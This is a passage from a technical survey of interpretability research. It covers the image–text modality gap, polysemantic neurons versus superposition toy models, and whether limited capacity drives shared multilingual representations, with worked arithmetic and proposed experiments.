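Even full sharing saves less across two modalities than across fifty languages. With 100,000 concepts, the separate code has 200,000 directions and the shared code has 100,001. For an input with 20 active concepts, the formula k log(d/k), where d is now the number of directions, gives about 184 dimensions for the separate code and 178 for the shared one, a 3% reduction. Adler and Shavit's lower bound on parameters would fall by a factor of about 2.1, but CLIP cannot benefit before the joint space because its two encoders have separate weights.

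### Whether the difference is the same for every concept

The most direct published measurement comes from Zhang and colleagues. They modelled the difference between an image embedding and its caption embedding as

image − caption = g + noise,

where g is constant and perpendicular to the directions in which images and captions vary. To test this, they divided images and captions from the COCO collection into random groups of 100 pairs and averaged the difference in each group. The averages had almost the same length, 0.83, and an average cosine of 0.99 with each other.

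Averaging over random pairs would hide differences between concepts, so this result is weaker support for one modality direction than it appears. A group of 100 pairs covers dogs, buses, kitchens and many other concepts, and the differences specific to each would largely cancel.

The cosine of 0.99 also gives a rough estimate of how much the averaging removed. If the pair-specific parts are independent, with a typical length r, averaging 100 of them divides their squared length by 100. Two group averages should then have a cosine of about

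g²/(g² + r²/100),

where g now stands for the length of the constant vector. A cosine of 0.99 implies that r² is about equal to g². Allowing for rounding, the constant vector accounts for somewhere between 40% and 67% of the squared difference between an image and its own caption. The rest varies from pair to pair.

Zhang and colleagues treat the leftover differences as random noise because the average cosine between those of two pairs was zero. But two random pairs usually show different things, so differences specific to each concept would also give an average cosine near zero. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.04 for random directions in 512 dimensions, so the leftover differences have some structure. A better test would average them separately for each concept, such as dogs and buses, and compare the averages.

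*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports that the distance between an image and its caption is nearly the same for all pairs in two datasets. The vectors from image to caption could still point in different directions. For example, the vectors for "dog" and "bus" could both have length 0.9 and be perpendicular.

Practical methods provide indirect evidence that a large part of the difference between modalities is constant. *TextME* (2026) describes a system that learns from text embeddings alone and accepts other modalities after subtracting each modality's average. Zhang and colleagues likewise trained an image captioner on captions alone. They subtracted the averages but also added random noise to the embeddings during training, so the captioner would tolerate the remaining differences. These methods would be unlikely to work if images and text used unrelated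 directions, but they can work if the directions are only similar.

The image and text distributions can still differ in shape after their averages are subtracted, and this difference may matter more for performance than the difference between the averages. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) divides the modality gap into these two parts and finds that the difference in shape better predicts performance on tasks that combine images and text.

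Comparing Lee and colleagues' directions across concepts could settle the question more directly. If every concept had the split calculated for "baseball", with the same d, the cosine between any two image directions would be 0.21 higher, and the cosine between an image direction and an unrelated text direction would be 0.21 lower. Unrelated image and text latents would then have an average distance of about 1.21 instead of 1. Lee and colleagues report how far apart the paired directions are, but not whether the differences for different concepts are parallel. Their SAEs include a constant term, which should absorb most of any constant gap, so the distances they found probably reflect differences specific to particular concepts.

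The aligned SAEs suggest the opposite, because a few very active latents accounted for most of the modality-specific variation, which would make the saving nearly full. But those SAEs did not reconstruct 11% to 26% of the variance in the embeddings, and that part could include small differences for individual concepts. The published data therefore support a large constant difference between images and text, but do not show how much of the remaining difference depends on the concept.

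### Language models that take images as input

All of these measurements come from models that represent a whole image or caption as one embedding, and nearly all come from contrastive models. In language models that accept images, an image encoder usually produces a series of vectors instead, an adapter converts them to the language model's input format, and the language model processes them with the same weights as text. These models could therefore save parameters by sharing directions. Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on both text and pictures, but firing on both is the weakest of the three tests.

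Using the same weights for images and text also makes similarity harder to interpret. Suppose a layer multiplies the first coordinate of its input by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. An image vector of (1, 1) and a text vector of (1, −1) are perpendicular before the layer. Afterwards they are (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the layer added no shared content.

*The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence of this effect in 13 models. The apparent alignment between images and text grew inside the language model. In every model, skipping the MLPs changed this alignment more than skipping attention did. The paper traces the effect to the matrix that produces each MLP's output, which pushes images and text towards the same few dominant directions. High cosine similarity in these models is therefore poor evidence for shared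 concepts unless researchers compare it with the similarity of unrelated images and text.

There is also less reason to expect a single modality direction. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) counts a direction in the adapter's output as modality-specific if text varies less than half as much along it as the other modality does. In one model that takes images, 53 such directions accounted for 71% of the variance, and the largest accounted for only 8%. Many of these directions may represent visual details that text rarely describes, rather than second copies of concepts such as "dog".

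The strongest evidence for sharing in these models comes from an intervention in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, which examines a transformer trained only on text before researchers connected it to an image encoder. Some of its neurons responded to particular content in images, and changing their activity could remove the corresponding concept from the model's captions. Neurons that developed for text can thus help turn an image into words. To show that images and text use the same direction, researchers would also need a swap test like the one for translations.

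## Testing whether mixed neurons fit the toy models

Superposition could explain why single neurons respond to unrelated languages, scripts and topics, which shared directions do not explain. Researchers often treat these mixed neurons as evidence for superposition. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the toy models predict anything about these neurons that other explanations do not.

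### Which features should share neurons

The simplest toy model says little about neurons, because its hidden layer has no nonlinearity and its axes are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer. It had ten features and five neurons, and each feature was three-quarters as important as the one before. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 models and examined the one with the lowest loss:

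| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 |
| 8% or less | 0 | 5 |

As features became rarer, mixed neurons replaced clean ones. At feature frequencies between 20% and 50%, the three most important features still had a neuron each, while the next three shared the other two neurons. At 4% or less, each feature activated a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each of the ten features can have its own pair, and each neuron helps represent four features. A later layer has to read both neurons in a pair to identify the feature.

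In other experiments, without the hidden ReLU, Elhage and colleagues changed which features occurred together. With four features in two dimensions, training gave opposite directions to features that never occurred together and perpendicular directions to features that always did. With six features in three co-occurring pairs, the model could not keep every pair perpendicular, so it placed the members of each pair side by side. When these features were common enough, each pair merged into a single direction.

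Together, these experiments suggest five predictions:

- Rare features take part in more mixing than common ones.
- Features that matter more to the loss get cleaner neurons.
- Features that exclude each other can overlap at little cost.
- Features that often occur together stay apart if there is room.
- Later layers read a feature from several neurons together.

The toy models' predictions about neurons are less secure than those about directions. In the toy model with a hidden ReLU, the ReLU does nothing useful for the task. If the hidden layer also has biases, training makes them all positive, which keeps the neurons in their linear range, so the ReLU has no effect.

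### Languages, scripts and modalities

Sparsity alone does not explain why a neuron would mix a language with a concept. A language may be rare in the training data, but nearly every token of text is in some language. Suppose 90% of tokens are in English, 2% are in Korean and 0.01% mention a dog. If the directions for "dog" and "Korean" overlap, Korean text disturbs the "dog" reading on 200 times as many tokens as mention a dog. If "dog" overlaps with "English" instead, the ratio is 9,000. A fixed bias could cancel the disturbance from English because English is almost always present, but the same bias would make the "dog" reading too low in every other language.

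Pairs of languages fit the toy models better. A token rarely belongs to both Korean and Irish, so the toy models predict that the directions for these two languages can overlap with little interference. The same is true of Thai and Greek script. But a language and its script nearly always occur together, so the toy models predict perpendicular directions for "Thai language" and "Thai script", or, if there is little room, one merged direction, which would lose almost no information.

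Each CLIP embedding represents either an image or a caption, never both. A feature found only in images, such as a blurred background, could therefore overlap with one found only in captions, such as a question mark, without interference. The separation is weaker in a language model that accepts images, because attention moves information between positions. The activations for a word can also represent an earlier picture.

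### The neuron that responds to Korean

Bricken and colleagues found the neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text in a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The neuron fits the prediction that features sharing a neuron rarely occur together, since a passage is rarely both Korean text and an HTTP request. But almost any four rare kinds of text would fit equally well.

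Suppose that two unrelated kinds of content each appear on 1% of tokens. They would coincide by chance on 0.01% of tokens, whereas mutually exclusive kinds would never coincide. This difference is hard to see by inspecting a neuron. A neuron that responds to four unrelated kinds of content, each on 1% of tokens, is active on about 4% of tokens. Two of the four coincide on about 0.06% of tokens, which is 1.5% of the tokens that activate the neuron. A random sample of 20 of these activating tokens would contain, on average, 0.3 with two kinds of content at once, so finding none would not show that the kinds were mutually exclusive.

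The SAE results give stronger support for superposition. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activity of the 512 neurons using dictionaries that ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied the one with 4,096 latents in detail. They argue that a typical latent is interpretable and that some respond to specific content that no single neuron isolates. However, they chose the size of the dictionary, so 4,096 is not a count of the model's features.

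The same researchers also found mixed neurons without superposition. They tried to prevent superposition by training models in which very few neurons, in some cases only one, could be active at a time. Individual neurons still responded to several features, as in their one-neuron example.

### French text and compound words

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives examples of both clean and mixed neurons. It covers seven language models from the Pythia family, made by the research group EleutherAI, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained linear probes to predict more than 100 features of text from only a few neurons, or just one.

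One neuron was active on French text and almost nothing else. Setting such a neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the average loss on French passages by 8% and barely changed the loss on other languages. In the largest model, which has about 44 times as many neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. The larger model may have other neurons with a similar function.

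A clean neuron for French fits the prediction about importance, since knowing the language helps to predict every word of a passage. But French is fairly rare in Pythia's mostly English training data, and the prediction about sparsity favours mixing rare features. The toy models could therefore accommodate either a clean or a mixed neuron for French. To test them, researchers would need to measure how much each language matters to the loss and how often it appears, then predict which languages should have clean neurons.

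Even the French neuron may not represent only one feature. It also responds to French names in non-French text, and the researchers note that it might respond to something too rare to appear in their samples.

Compound words gave the opposite result. For each of 21 phrases, such as "social security", the researchers looked for neurons that responded to the phrase but not to either word in other phrases. Many neurons distinguished a phrase almost perfectly in the test data but responded to many unrelated phrases in a wider range of text. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and to the beginning of "International Covenant". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at those 20 examples could easily have classified it as a neuron for German.

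The model can still detect "social security" by combining several of these neurons. If three neurons each respond to one in 100 two-word phrases, and their responses to other phrases are independent, only about one other phrase in a million activates all three. In a Pythia model with one billion parameters, the researchers could separate "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they tested by adding up the activations of three mixed neurons.

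Two-word phrases are the best example here of a language model behaving as the toy models predict. They are numerous and individually rare, and they never coincide because exactly one ends at each token. As predicted, the model represents each phrase with several mixed neurons. But needing several neurons to detect a feature does not always indicate superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the example of a probe for living female footballers, which might combine separate neurons for living people, women and football.

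### Weight norms and biases

A layer that reads many overlapping features should also have recognisable weights. Suppose ten features point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, and only one is active at a time. Neighbouring directions are 36° apart, with a dot product of 0.81. A neuron that should respond to one feature and ignore its neighbours needs to turn a dot product of 1 into an output of 1, and a dot product of 0.81 into 0. It can do this with

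ReLU(5.2 × dot product − 4.2).

With 100 features on the circle, the weight would have to be about 507 and the bias about −506. Tighter packing therefore requires larger input weights and more negative biases.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* tested whether mixed neurons fit the toy models by multiplying the size of each neuron's input weights by its bias. This product differed sharply between the early layers and the rest, in the direction the toy models predict. The researchers conclude that roughly the first quarter of the layers use much more superposition than later ones.

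The measurement is consistent with the toy models, but it also fits neurons that detect two conditions at once. For example, a neuron that responds to "security" only after "social" can add a signal for each word and subtract 1. It then has a negative bias even if its layer has spare capacity.

If the early layers do contain the most superposition, then superposition and feature sharing peak at different depths. Harrasse and colleagues found that evenly multilingual latents were most common in the middle layers and less common in the early ones. The two studies used different models and methods, so the comparison is rough. Still, it doesn't support the idea that feature sharing and mixed neurons both result from the same shortage of capacity.

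### Rotated directions and chance collisions

Rotated perpendicular directions, as in the example with dogs and languages, also produce mixed neurons. Such directions cause no interference, so it would not matter whether the features behind a mixed neuron often occurred together. Extra neurons would not make the existing ones less mixed either, because the layer already has enough. The toy networks that avoided their hidden ReLU show how a layer could end up with rotated directions. If a neuron always stays in its linear range, training does little to align features with it.

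Lecomte and colleagues (2024) proposed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that mixed neurons can also begin as chance collisions, when random starting weights put several features on one neuron. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a constant fraction of these collisions produces mixed neurons, even if there are more neurons than features.

A simple count shows how slowly extra width would remove such collisions. If each of n features starts on one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that start on the same neuron is

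n(n − 1)/(2m).

If each feature is assigned to a neuron at random, 4,096 features and 4,096 neurons give about 2,048 pairs of features that share a neuron. Doubling the number of neurons halves this to 1,024, and reducing it to one pair would take about 8.4 million neurons. Superposition predicts a much sharper change, because directions no longer have to overlap once the layer has a dimension for every feature.

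Chance collisions should also differ between training runs, since each run starts from different random weights. But they may produce the same pattern of co-occurrence that the toy models predict for superposition. When two colliding features often occur together, the collision causes errors that training can reduce by separating them. A collision between features that never occur together does little harm, so training is unlikely to remove it. The collisions that survive would then involve features that rarely occur together.

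Starting conditions affected mixing in another early experiment. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes small networks that started training with negative biases. They ended up with about as little mixing as the best network trained with a penalty on activity, and had a lower loss on the task. The amount of mixing therefore depended partly on the path training took, and more mixing did not always mean better performance.

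### Combined conditions and shared spelling

A neuron may respond to both a concept and a language because the model needs to detect the combination. To write "Hund" instead of "dog", for example, a model could use a neuron that is active only when the concept is "dog" and the output language is German. Two simple neurons show the difference between this and ordinary mixing:

| Input | Mixed neuron: ReLU(0.6 dog + 0.6 German) | Combination neuron: ReLU(dog + German − 1) |
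|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Dog in English | 0.6 | 0 |
| German, no dog | 0.6 | 0 |
| Dog in German | 1.2 | 1 |

Both neurons respond most strongly to German text about dogs, so their strongest examples would look alike. They differ when the text is German or about dogs but not both. Researchers could tell them apart by testing all four combinations of language and topic, although a neuron with a moderate negative bias would fall between the two.

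Combination neurons should involve contents that occur together often enough for the combination to be useful, whereas the toy models predict that contents can overlap with little interference when they rarely occur together. These neurons are especially necessary in a model with a shared code for words like "gift", where a linear reading fails.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that some apparently mixed neurons respond to the form of a word with several meanings, such as "bank", before the model distinguishes between those meanings. They compared neuron activity in nine models, using 407 English words with at least two meanings. The same word used with two different meanings activated more similar sets of neurons than two words with the same meaning. In Llama-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the synonyms.

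The researchers examined neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic. About 57% of the input pairs that activated these neurons shared a word form, but this figure applies only to test sentences containing ambiguous words. Correcting the score for word form changed the classification of only about 10% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, though the researchers consider this a conservative estimate. Shared spelling therefore explains some of the mixing, but probably not most of it.

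In a multilingual model, shared spelling could also make a neuron appear to mix languages. A neuron for the letters "gift" would respond to English text about presents and German text about poison. Ait Hou and Hwa tested only English, so it is unknown how common such neurons are. Spelling cannot explain a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests, which share hardly any characters.

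### Helpful interference

In the toy models, interference is mainly an error to remove. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also help if the interfering features tend to occur together.

Suppose the directions for "December" and "Christmas" each have a squared length of 0.7, and their dot product is 0.3. When both words are present, the reading for "Christmas" is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, the correct value, and 0.3 of it comes from the overlap. Perpendicular directions would each need a squared length of 1 to give the same reading, for a total of 2 instead of 1.4. The overlap causes an error when "December" appears without "Christmas", because the reading for "Christmas" is then 0.3 instead of 0. A negative bias and a ReLU can remove that error, as in the original toy model.

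To test this on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words. They divided the text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of these words appeared in each block. This gave about 1.6 million training examples, each a list of 10,000 zeros and ones. They trained Elhage and colleagues' original toy model to compress each list and rebuild it.

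With 200 dimensions, the directions for related words formed clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. With 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker, but they returned after adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training language models. Weight decay favours helpful interference because a model can use it with smaller weights. To represent d words separately and filter out the interference, a model needs directions whose squared lengths add up to about d. A model that relies entirely on correlations between words needs a total equal only to the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, the totals would be about 10,000 and 800.

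"Beatles" and the band members' surnames, for example, were too rare to get nearly separate dimensions, and the model reconstructed each of them badly when it was the only word in the input. But in real passages, the model recovered more than half of each word's variance. Other words in the passage improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the test passages that contained it.

The same model could also filter out interference. In a version with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the chosen standard, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear one. Prieto and colleagues conclude that the two mechanisms can coexist, sometimes for the same word.

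Their result reverses the toy models' usual prediction about co-occurrence. Contents that often appear together would overlap because they appear together, and not only because the layer lacks room to separate them. In Elhage and colleagues' models, co-occurring features also ended up side by side when space was short, but this was a second-best solution to separating them.

Helpful interference could explain a direction for Korean text that overlaps with one for Seoul, but not a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests. The experiment is better evidence about directions than about neurons, because its hidden layer has no nonlinearity. It also counts words as occurring together if they appear anywhere in the same 20 lines or paragraphs, whereas a language model has a separate activation vector for each token.

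### Whether different models mix the same contents

If mixing were arbitrary, two models trained separately should mix different contents. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, compared GPT-2 Small with the smallest Pythia model, using SAEs with 32,768 latents for each part of each model. They looked for pairs of latents whose directions overlapped but whose descriptions had little in common. A language model wrote the descriptions, and the researchers used text embeddings to measure how similar they were.

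Gong and colleagues found 459,229 such pairs that had a counterpart in the other model. The latents in each pair had a cosine similarity above 0.4. Two language models then looked for a less obvious connection, such as a shared cause or setting, and at least one of them found a plausible one in 27.7% of the pairs. Both models judged one pair, Beethoven and frustration, to be unrelated, but Gong and colleagues suggest that the two may occur together in writing about his deafness.

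The overlaps also affected behaviour. Adding one latent's direction to the activations raised the probability of words associated with the other latent, and the effect grew with the overlap. Some of this carried over to larger models. The researchers began prompts for Llama-3.1-70B with words that activated overlapping latents in both small models. Words whose latents overlapped strongly with latents for places brought place names into the model's top 30 predictions 28.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% for random words. Several other types of content showed no clear effect.

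Gong and colleagues argue that these results challenge the view that mixing is an accident of training. Chance collisions alone can't easily explain the results, since the two models started from different random weights. But a single dictionary of 32,768 latents contains about 537 million pairs, so a fairly loose standard for matching pairs across models could produce many coincidences. Repeating the search with shuffled descriptions would show how many matches to expect by chance. The researchers also selected overlaps that the models shared, so the results don't show how much of the remaining mixing differs between models.

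Agreement between models is compatible with superposition. Elhage and colleagues expected correlations in the data to strongly influence which features share neurons, so models trained on similar data should have similar groupings. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, confirmed this in small classifiers with fewer dimensions than classes. They made small changes to inputs that made one classifier misclassify them, then tried the same changes on another classifier. As stronger correlations in the data made the classifiers' directions more alike, the changes' success rate on the second classifier rose from 5% to 98%.

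Another result from Gong and colleagues favours helpful interference over the overlap of mutually exclusive features. They matched each of 3,800 strongly overlapping pairs with a pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar but whose directions overlapped much less. A language model judged the strongly overlapping pair to be more closely related 64.3% of the time, against 50% by chance. Contents with overlapping directions therefore tend to be slightly more related than their descriptions suggest. One would expect the reverse if the overlaps mainly joined mutually exclusive contents. However, the search covered only directions that point partly the same way, while the toy models tend to put mutually exclusive features in opposite directions. The comparison also did not count how often the contents occurred together, which is different from being related.

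### A test that could separate the explanations

A more decisive study would count how often the contents that share a neuron occur together, and compare them with equally frequent contents that do not. For two contents a and b, the natural measure is

r = P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)),

where P is the share of tokens on which a content is present. A value of 1 means that the contents coincide as often as chance predicts, and 0 means that they never do. The matched pairs are needed because many contents have an r well below or above 1 whether or not they share a neuron.

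Pairs of languages would be nearly useless for this comparison. Korean and Irish have an r close to 0, so they would look mutually exclusive even if they shared a neuron by accident. Pairs of a language and a topic are more informative. If a neuron responds to Korean and to one topic, researchers could check whether that topic is rarer in Korean text than other topics of the same overall frequency.

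The study would need a lot of text. Two unrelated contents that each appear on 1% of tokens coincide about 100 times in a million tokens, with a standard deviation of about 10, so a million tokens would be enough to detect a 30% reduction in coincidences. For contents that each appear on 0.1% of tokens, the same precision would take 100 million tokens. Real text would require more, because neighbouring tokens are usually about the same thing.

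Researchers would then train the same model with wider and narrower layers, and with different random starting weights. The explanations predict different combinations of results:

| Explanation | How often contents that share a neuron occur together, compared with matched pairs | Effect of a wider layer | Same groupings after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, with interference filtered out | Less often | Mixing falls sharply once there is room | Often |
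| Rotated perpendicular directions | No difference | Little change | Unlikely |
| Chance collisions | No difference, or less often | Mixing falls slowly | Unlikely |
| Combination neurons | More often | Little change | Often |
| Helpful interference | More often | Mixing falls, but less with weight decay | Often |

Low co-occurrence alone would not show that mixed neurons fit the toy models, because chance collisions can also produce it. The study would have to distinguish these two explanations by measuring the effect of width and comparing training runs. A real layer may contain several kinds of mixed neuron, so the study should report results for each neuron as well as the average.

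The contents should come from labelled text, such as parallel translations marked for language and topic, not from SAE latents. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows mathematically that SAEs tend to mix features that often occur together, even if they are not positively correlated. Using latents to define the contents could therefore create the pattern that the study is meant to detect.

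No published study appears to have run this whole test on any model, multilingual or not. The comparison by Gong and colleagues comes closest to the first half, but it matched pairs by how similar their descriptions were instead of by frequency.

Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Kong and colleagues (2026), who widened layers by splitting each neuron into several with fewer connections, without changing the total number of nonzero weights. On artificial logic tasks, this reduced measures of mixing and improved accuracy, most of all where neurons had been carrying the most features. It also improved image classifiers, including some built on CLIP embeddings. These results suggest that crowding causes some of the mixing and hurts performance. But splitting neurons at random worked nearly as well as splitting them by design, and a neuron with fewer connections tends to respond to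 fewer features whatever originally caused the mixing.

Larger Pythia models used fewer neurons per feature to represent programming languages and facts about people, as expected if extra room reduces mixing. The number used for compound words changed surprisingly little. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* suggests that larger models also learn rarer features and divide broad features into narrower ones, so a wider layer can be as crowded as a narrow one. Besides comparing small and large models, a width experiment would therefore have to track the same content across widths and estimate how many new features each wider layer had learned.

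## Testing whether limited capacity causes sharing

Sharing can save capacity even if a shortage of capacity doesn't cause the sharing. Examples in fifty languages can all train one "dog" direction, so a model might learn a shared direction faster than fifty separate ones even if it had room for them all.

If limited capacity causes sharing, smaller models should share more than larger ones trained on the same data. Giving a model of fixed size more languages or more facts to learn should also increase sharing, because it leaves less room for separate copies.

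However, a model with too little capacity can also let more directions overlap or leave features out, as Elhage and colleagues' small networks did with the least important ones. A model that never learns the Irish word for dog can't use the same direction for "dog" in Irish and English, so very small models may share less simply because they have learned less. Ideally, a test would compare models of different sizes that perform equally well in each language.

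Parameters are more likely than dimensions to be the scarce resource. For fifty languages, the shared code needed only about 28% fewer dimensions than the separate code, but its lower bound on parameters was 67 times smaller.

### Evidence from BERT and BLOOM

Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality*, proposed that a shortage of parameters makes BERT multilingual. BERT is an early Google model that learns by filling in missing words. They argued that a model forced to use its parameters efficiently will exploit the structure that languages share. Their experiments linked multilinguality to the number of parameters and the length of training. Overparameterised models, those with more parameters than the task requires, tended to be less multilingual.

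The scarcity explanation predicts this, but another of Dufter and Schütze's results shows that scarcity is not enough. When they reversed the word order of one language and kept its structure otherwise identical, the model was no longer multilingual. The reversal leaves the model's capacity unchanged but probably makes the correspondence between the two languages harder to find. Training length also complicates comparisons of model size, because a small and a large model may be at different stages of learning after the same number of steps.

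In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank looked for signs of compression during training. They used saved copies of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 560 million parameters, from different points in its training. They chose 200 word senses, such as "house" and "earthquake", and collected English sentences with and without each one, which they translated into the other languages. For each neuron, they measured how well its activation separated the sentences that contained the concept from the rest. Each concept therefore had a list of neuron scores in every language, and they compared these lists in three ways:

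- the correlation between two languages' scores over all neurons
- the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring neurons in each language
- the mutual information, or how much a concept's representation in one language reveals about its representation in another.

The languages were weakly aligned after 1,000 training steps and much more strongly after 400,000. The alignment also affected what the model wrote. When Riemenschneider and Frank used Spanish text to find the neurons for a concept and then manipulated those neurons, the later model wrote about that concept in English.

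They also trained classifiers to identify the language of a sentence from the activations of one randomly chosen token. At step 1,000, accuracy was high in every layer. By step 400,000, it had fallen to 57% in the first layer. It was higher in the next few layers, lower again in the middle of the model, and high near the output. This is weaker evidence of sharing than the concept neurons, because the language can remain easy to identify even when all concepts share directions.

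Neither change isolates the effect of capacity, because BLOOM-560M had the same number of parameters throughout training. The model may have run out of room for separate representations, as Riemenschneider and Frank propose. But it may also have learned easy differences between languages, such as vocabulary, before it learned what they have in common. Riemenschneider and Frank confirmed their main findings in BLOOM-7B1, which has about 13 times as many parameters, so the changes do not seem to require a particularly small model.

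### Larger models that share more

Anthropic reports that larger models share more circuitry across languages, the opposite of what we would expect if limited capacity caused sharing. When it asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same central features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that language-independent circuits were more prominent in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model.

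The two commercial models may also differ in training data and length of training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. The smaller model may also have lacked some of the abstract concepts that Haiku could share across languages. The models that Harrasse and colleagues trained differ in a similar way. Latents were most evenly multilingual in the middle layers of the 12-layer models, but a four-layer model did not show this pattern.

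In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by training two models, with 86 million and 307 million parameters, on the same data and the same amount of text in 16 languages. Pixel language models read text as an image instead of dividing it into tokens. To measure alignment, the researchers subtracted each language's average embedding, then checked whether a sentence was closer to its translation than to a sentence with a different meaning.

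The larger model aligned the languages better in its intermediate layers. In the last layer, the smaller model matched and even slightly overtook it. If limited capacity causes sharing, the smaller model should align the languages better. The results from the intermediate layers contradict this prediction, and those from the last layer give it little support. However, each model was trained only once, and the larger one also had twice as many layers.

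Adding languages did not have the predicted effect either. Kesen and colleagues trained 86-million-parameter models on 4, 8 and 16 languages, with the same amount of data per language, and tested them on the same four languages. Alignment in the last layer was best with 4 languages and worst with 16. The model with 16 languages also performed worse on those four languages in all five benchmarks. The extra languages therefore probably did compete for capacity, but this competition came with weaker alignment.

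### Facts in two artificial languages

The most controlled experiments are in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, a Google DeepMind paper by Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025). They trained transformers with about 2 million parameters on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. They wrote these facts in two artificial languages made of sentence templates filled with random tokens. The languages shared only the tokens for names, cities and years.

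The researchers varied the proportion of parallel facts, which appeared in both languages, from 0 to 30%. The other facts appeared in only one language. They then tested whether a model could recall a fact in the language it had learned it in and in the other language. Recall was always above 99% in the original language but ranged from 40% to 100% in the other. The models therefore knew the facts about equally well but differed in how much they shared them between languages.

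To measure sharing inside the models, Blum and colleagues recorded the activations just before the model named the city or year. Their language unification score is

average cosine between languages / average cosine within a language,

where both averages compare different ways of stating the same fact. If two English statements of a fact have a cosine of 0.8 and an English and a Spanish statement have a cosine of 0.4, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means that changing the language makes no more difference than rephrasing the sentence.

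Across many training runs, the score correlated with recall in the other language at 0.97. The share of parallel facts also correlated strongly with recall, so it could account for part of this relationship. The score has other limits too. An untrained model scores about 1 because it has not yet learned to separate the languages. A model with a large language direction could score low even if its concept directions were identical in both languages.

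The researchers also calculated the score from gradients, which show how each training example would change the model's parameters. This version's correlation with recall was 0.94. Two examples with similar gradients adjust similar parameters, so the models that transferred facts well seem to have shared parameters as well as directions.

### Why the artificial languages separated

Blum and colleagues attribute the differences to how much the language of the data reveals about the answer and how easy that language is to recognise. Suppose that 80% of the people described in one language were born in Bern and 20% in Madrid, with the proportions reversed in the other language. Before a model has learned any individual facts, it can lower its loss from 0.69 to 0.50 just by recognising the language. Once it has memorised where each person was born, the language no longer helps it predict the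 answer, but by then the model may have organised its representations by language.

To test the first property, the researchers added the same number of new facts to two copies of a dataset. In one copy, the new facts made each city and year equally common in both languages, while in the other they increased the existing differences in frequency. Recall across languages was worse in the second copy, although the share of parallel facts was the same in both.

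To test the second property, they trained models that read one character at a time. In one version, both languages were in lower case. In the other, one language was in capitals, which made it easier to recognise. Models transferred more facts when both languages were in lower case. The models were the same size and had the same facts to learn in both versions, so a shortage of capacity can't explain the difference.

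The parallel facts also allow a test of the scarcity explanation. A model with separate representations for each language has to store a fact twice only if the fact appears in both languages. Sharing therefore saves more capacity when there are more parallel facts, so scarcity could explain why they improved transfer. But transfer sometimes occurred with no parallel facts, when no fact would have been stored twice anyway. Sharing could still have saved some of the parameters used to recognise a question and look up the answer.

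Blum and colleagues also trained models with one-tenth and ten times as many parameters, and report that size was not "a substantial variable". Training on ten times as many facts left less capacity for each fact but did not improve transfer either. Penalising large weights strongly, rather than not at all, also made little difference.

However, these models may never have been short of capacity. Of the 5,000 facts, 30% were parallel, so separate representations would store 1,500 facts a second time. Choosing one of 100 cities takes about 6.6 bits, so the extra copies would take about 10,000 bits in a model with 2 million parameters. Even a model one-tenth that size would have 20 parameters for each extra bit. Sharing also saves much less with two languages than it would with fifty. The experiments show that models can share or separate languages for reasons unrelated to scarcity, but a shortage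 of capacity might still increase sharing.

The results also suggest another explanation for what happened in BLOOM. In Blum and colleagues' models, when language was informative, the share of variance it explained grew quickly during training and then shrank. BLOOM's early language-specific representations could have faded in the same way, as the model learned better ways to predict the next word.

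There is some evidence that recognisable languages share less in full-sized models too. In four open models, Blum and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.69 between how much vocabulary a language shared with English and how consistently the model answered factual questions in the two languages. But languages with a common vocabulary are often related or use the same script, so this correlation does not show that recognisability itself is the cause.

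### The cost of adding languages

If languages share most of a model's parameters, adding another should require few new ones. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured this cost as part of 774 training experiments. For the cost of adding languages, they trained models with between 10 million and 8 billion parameters on mixtures of up to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text in each. They fitted the loss in each language with the formula

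L = L∞ + A K^0.11/N^α + B K^−0.04/D^β.

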